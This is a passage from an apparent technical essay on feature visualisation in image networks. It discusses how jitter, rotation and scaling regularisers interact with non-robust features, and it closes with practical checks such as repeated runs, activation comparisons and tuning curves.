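A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both improve accuracy.

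To show that such features exist, they picked a new class for each training image, changed the image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the dataset looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered test photographs well. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

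Engstrom and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, apply this concern to visualisation. They write that regularising visualisations from ordinary networks helps only somewhat and may suppress useful features.

The usual defence of transformations is that a picture should explain how a unit responds to real inputs. *Feature Visualization* describes the noise as a kind of "cheating" that activates neurons in ways that do not occur in real life. This defence is convincing for noise that depends on the sampling grid, because natural images occur at every alignment to that grid.

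The definition of a useful feature from Ilyas and colleagues gives the same result for a linear filter that responds to two-pixel stripes with +a at one alignment and −a at the other. Moving a photograph by one pixel changes the sign of the response f(x) but not the label y. If both alignments are equally common, the average of y · f(x) is zero, so the feature is not useful. Under a channel objective, whole-pixel jitter therefore removes stripes that do not help classification and keeps fine patterns that help at every alignment.

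This defence does not cover every transformation in the recipe. Interpolation during rotation and scaling weakens fine patterns at all alignments, including useful ones. Most photographs are also upright, with the sky usually at the top, so averaging over 45 degrees of rotation includes orientations that the network rarely encounters. Large shifts of the image cause the same problem for a single unit whose response depends on where an object normally appears in the frame.

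Whether jitter hides something important also depends on what the picture is for. Someone studying adversarial attacks needs to know about patterns that work at only one alignment, because an attacker can choose the alignment. A jittered picture leaves these patterns out.

Not every fine pattern in an unregularised picture reflects a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have made adversarial examples that do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. The noise in a visualisation could reflect both useful features and bugs, which cannot be told apart by appearance.

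*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful and points out that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or whiskers. If so, a picture with less noise could still show the larger pattern that the fine detail belongs to, and hiding the detail would matter less.

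Every method of making the picture readable involves a choice about what counts as a plausible image. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation" and advises against using a single image to represent a network's internal state. Fel and colleagues want to use as few assumptions as possible to minimise bias in the pictures, yet much of MACO's improvement in naturalness comes from its crop and noise.

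A picture made without these assumptions may not be faithful either, so both kinds need evidence from outside the optimisation. Geirhos and colleagues built circuits into networks that made visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled natural images. They also proved that visualisation can reliably explain only a very small class of functions, which does not include general black-box networks.

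### Practical checks

A researcher can begin by repeating the visualisation at several transformation strengths, including zero. It is best to vary shift, rotation and scale separately, since Szokalski and Modrzejewski changed all three together between levels, which leaves unclear which one produced the cables. The shifts should range from about the layer's total stride up towards the width of the receptive field. A pattern that appears at all strengths is less likely to be a product of one setting.

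Comparing transformation strengths requires several runs at each strength, because the pictures also vary for other reasons. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports different pictures even with a fixed random seed, and therefore shows six runs from the same initial noise for each class. A difference between strengths is little evidence of an effect if it is no larger than the variation between repeated runs at the same strength.

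Choosing one picture from these runs can introduce another bias. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) visualised a model that predicts brain activity, including in a region known to respond to faces. The run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest face, so the paper recommends choosing representative pictures by inspection. That works for an illustration, but a researcher who always chooses the most face-like result will find that the region responds to faces. Showing all the runs avoids this bias.

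Researchers should measure the activation on the finished picture, without any transformation, at the position they want to explain. If a ReLU follows the unit, the value before the ReLU is more informative, because it distinguishes a picture that barely fails to activate the unit from one that strongly inhibits it. The reversed stripes from the linear example would give a negative value.

The unit's activation on the visualisation can be compared with its activations on dataset images. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study, one autoencoder feature reached 10.6 in a visualisation, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. A value far above the normal range means the picture exaggerates the feature. If the visualisation activates the unit less than the best photographs do, the transformations may have prevented the search from finding what the unit responds to most.

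A short final phase without jitter can show whether position was the problem. If the activation rises sharply while the pattern moves or rearranges, the unit depends on details that the shifts had blurred. If regular stripes appear at the spacing of one of the network's strides, the search is exploiting the sampling grid again. The phase should start from a picture that already activates the unit, or use the value before the ReLU, because a ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative.

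Photographs should cover the whole range of activations, not just the top few. Cammarata and colleagues labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the visualisation, and weaker ones came from flatter or slightly rotated curves. Many of the images that activated the unit most showed clocks, so they traced which parts of each image had contributed to the unit's activation to check that it was responding to curves and not to clocks.

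Researchers can then use tuning curves to test the specific property that a transformation may have altered. They draw simple stimuli, change one property at a time and record the activation. If rotating the stimulus by 5 degrees or less substantially reduces the response, the standard rotation is too strong for that unit. Drawing the same pattern in different places measures the unit's tolerance to shifts. Comparing stimuli with and without a fine detail can show whether the unit responds to that detail. Cammarata and colleagues found no clear explanation for the small perpendicular lines along the curves in their visualisations, so these lines would be a good test case.
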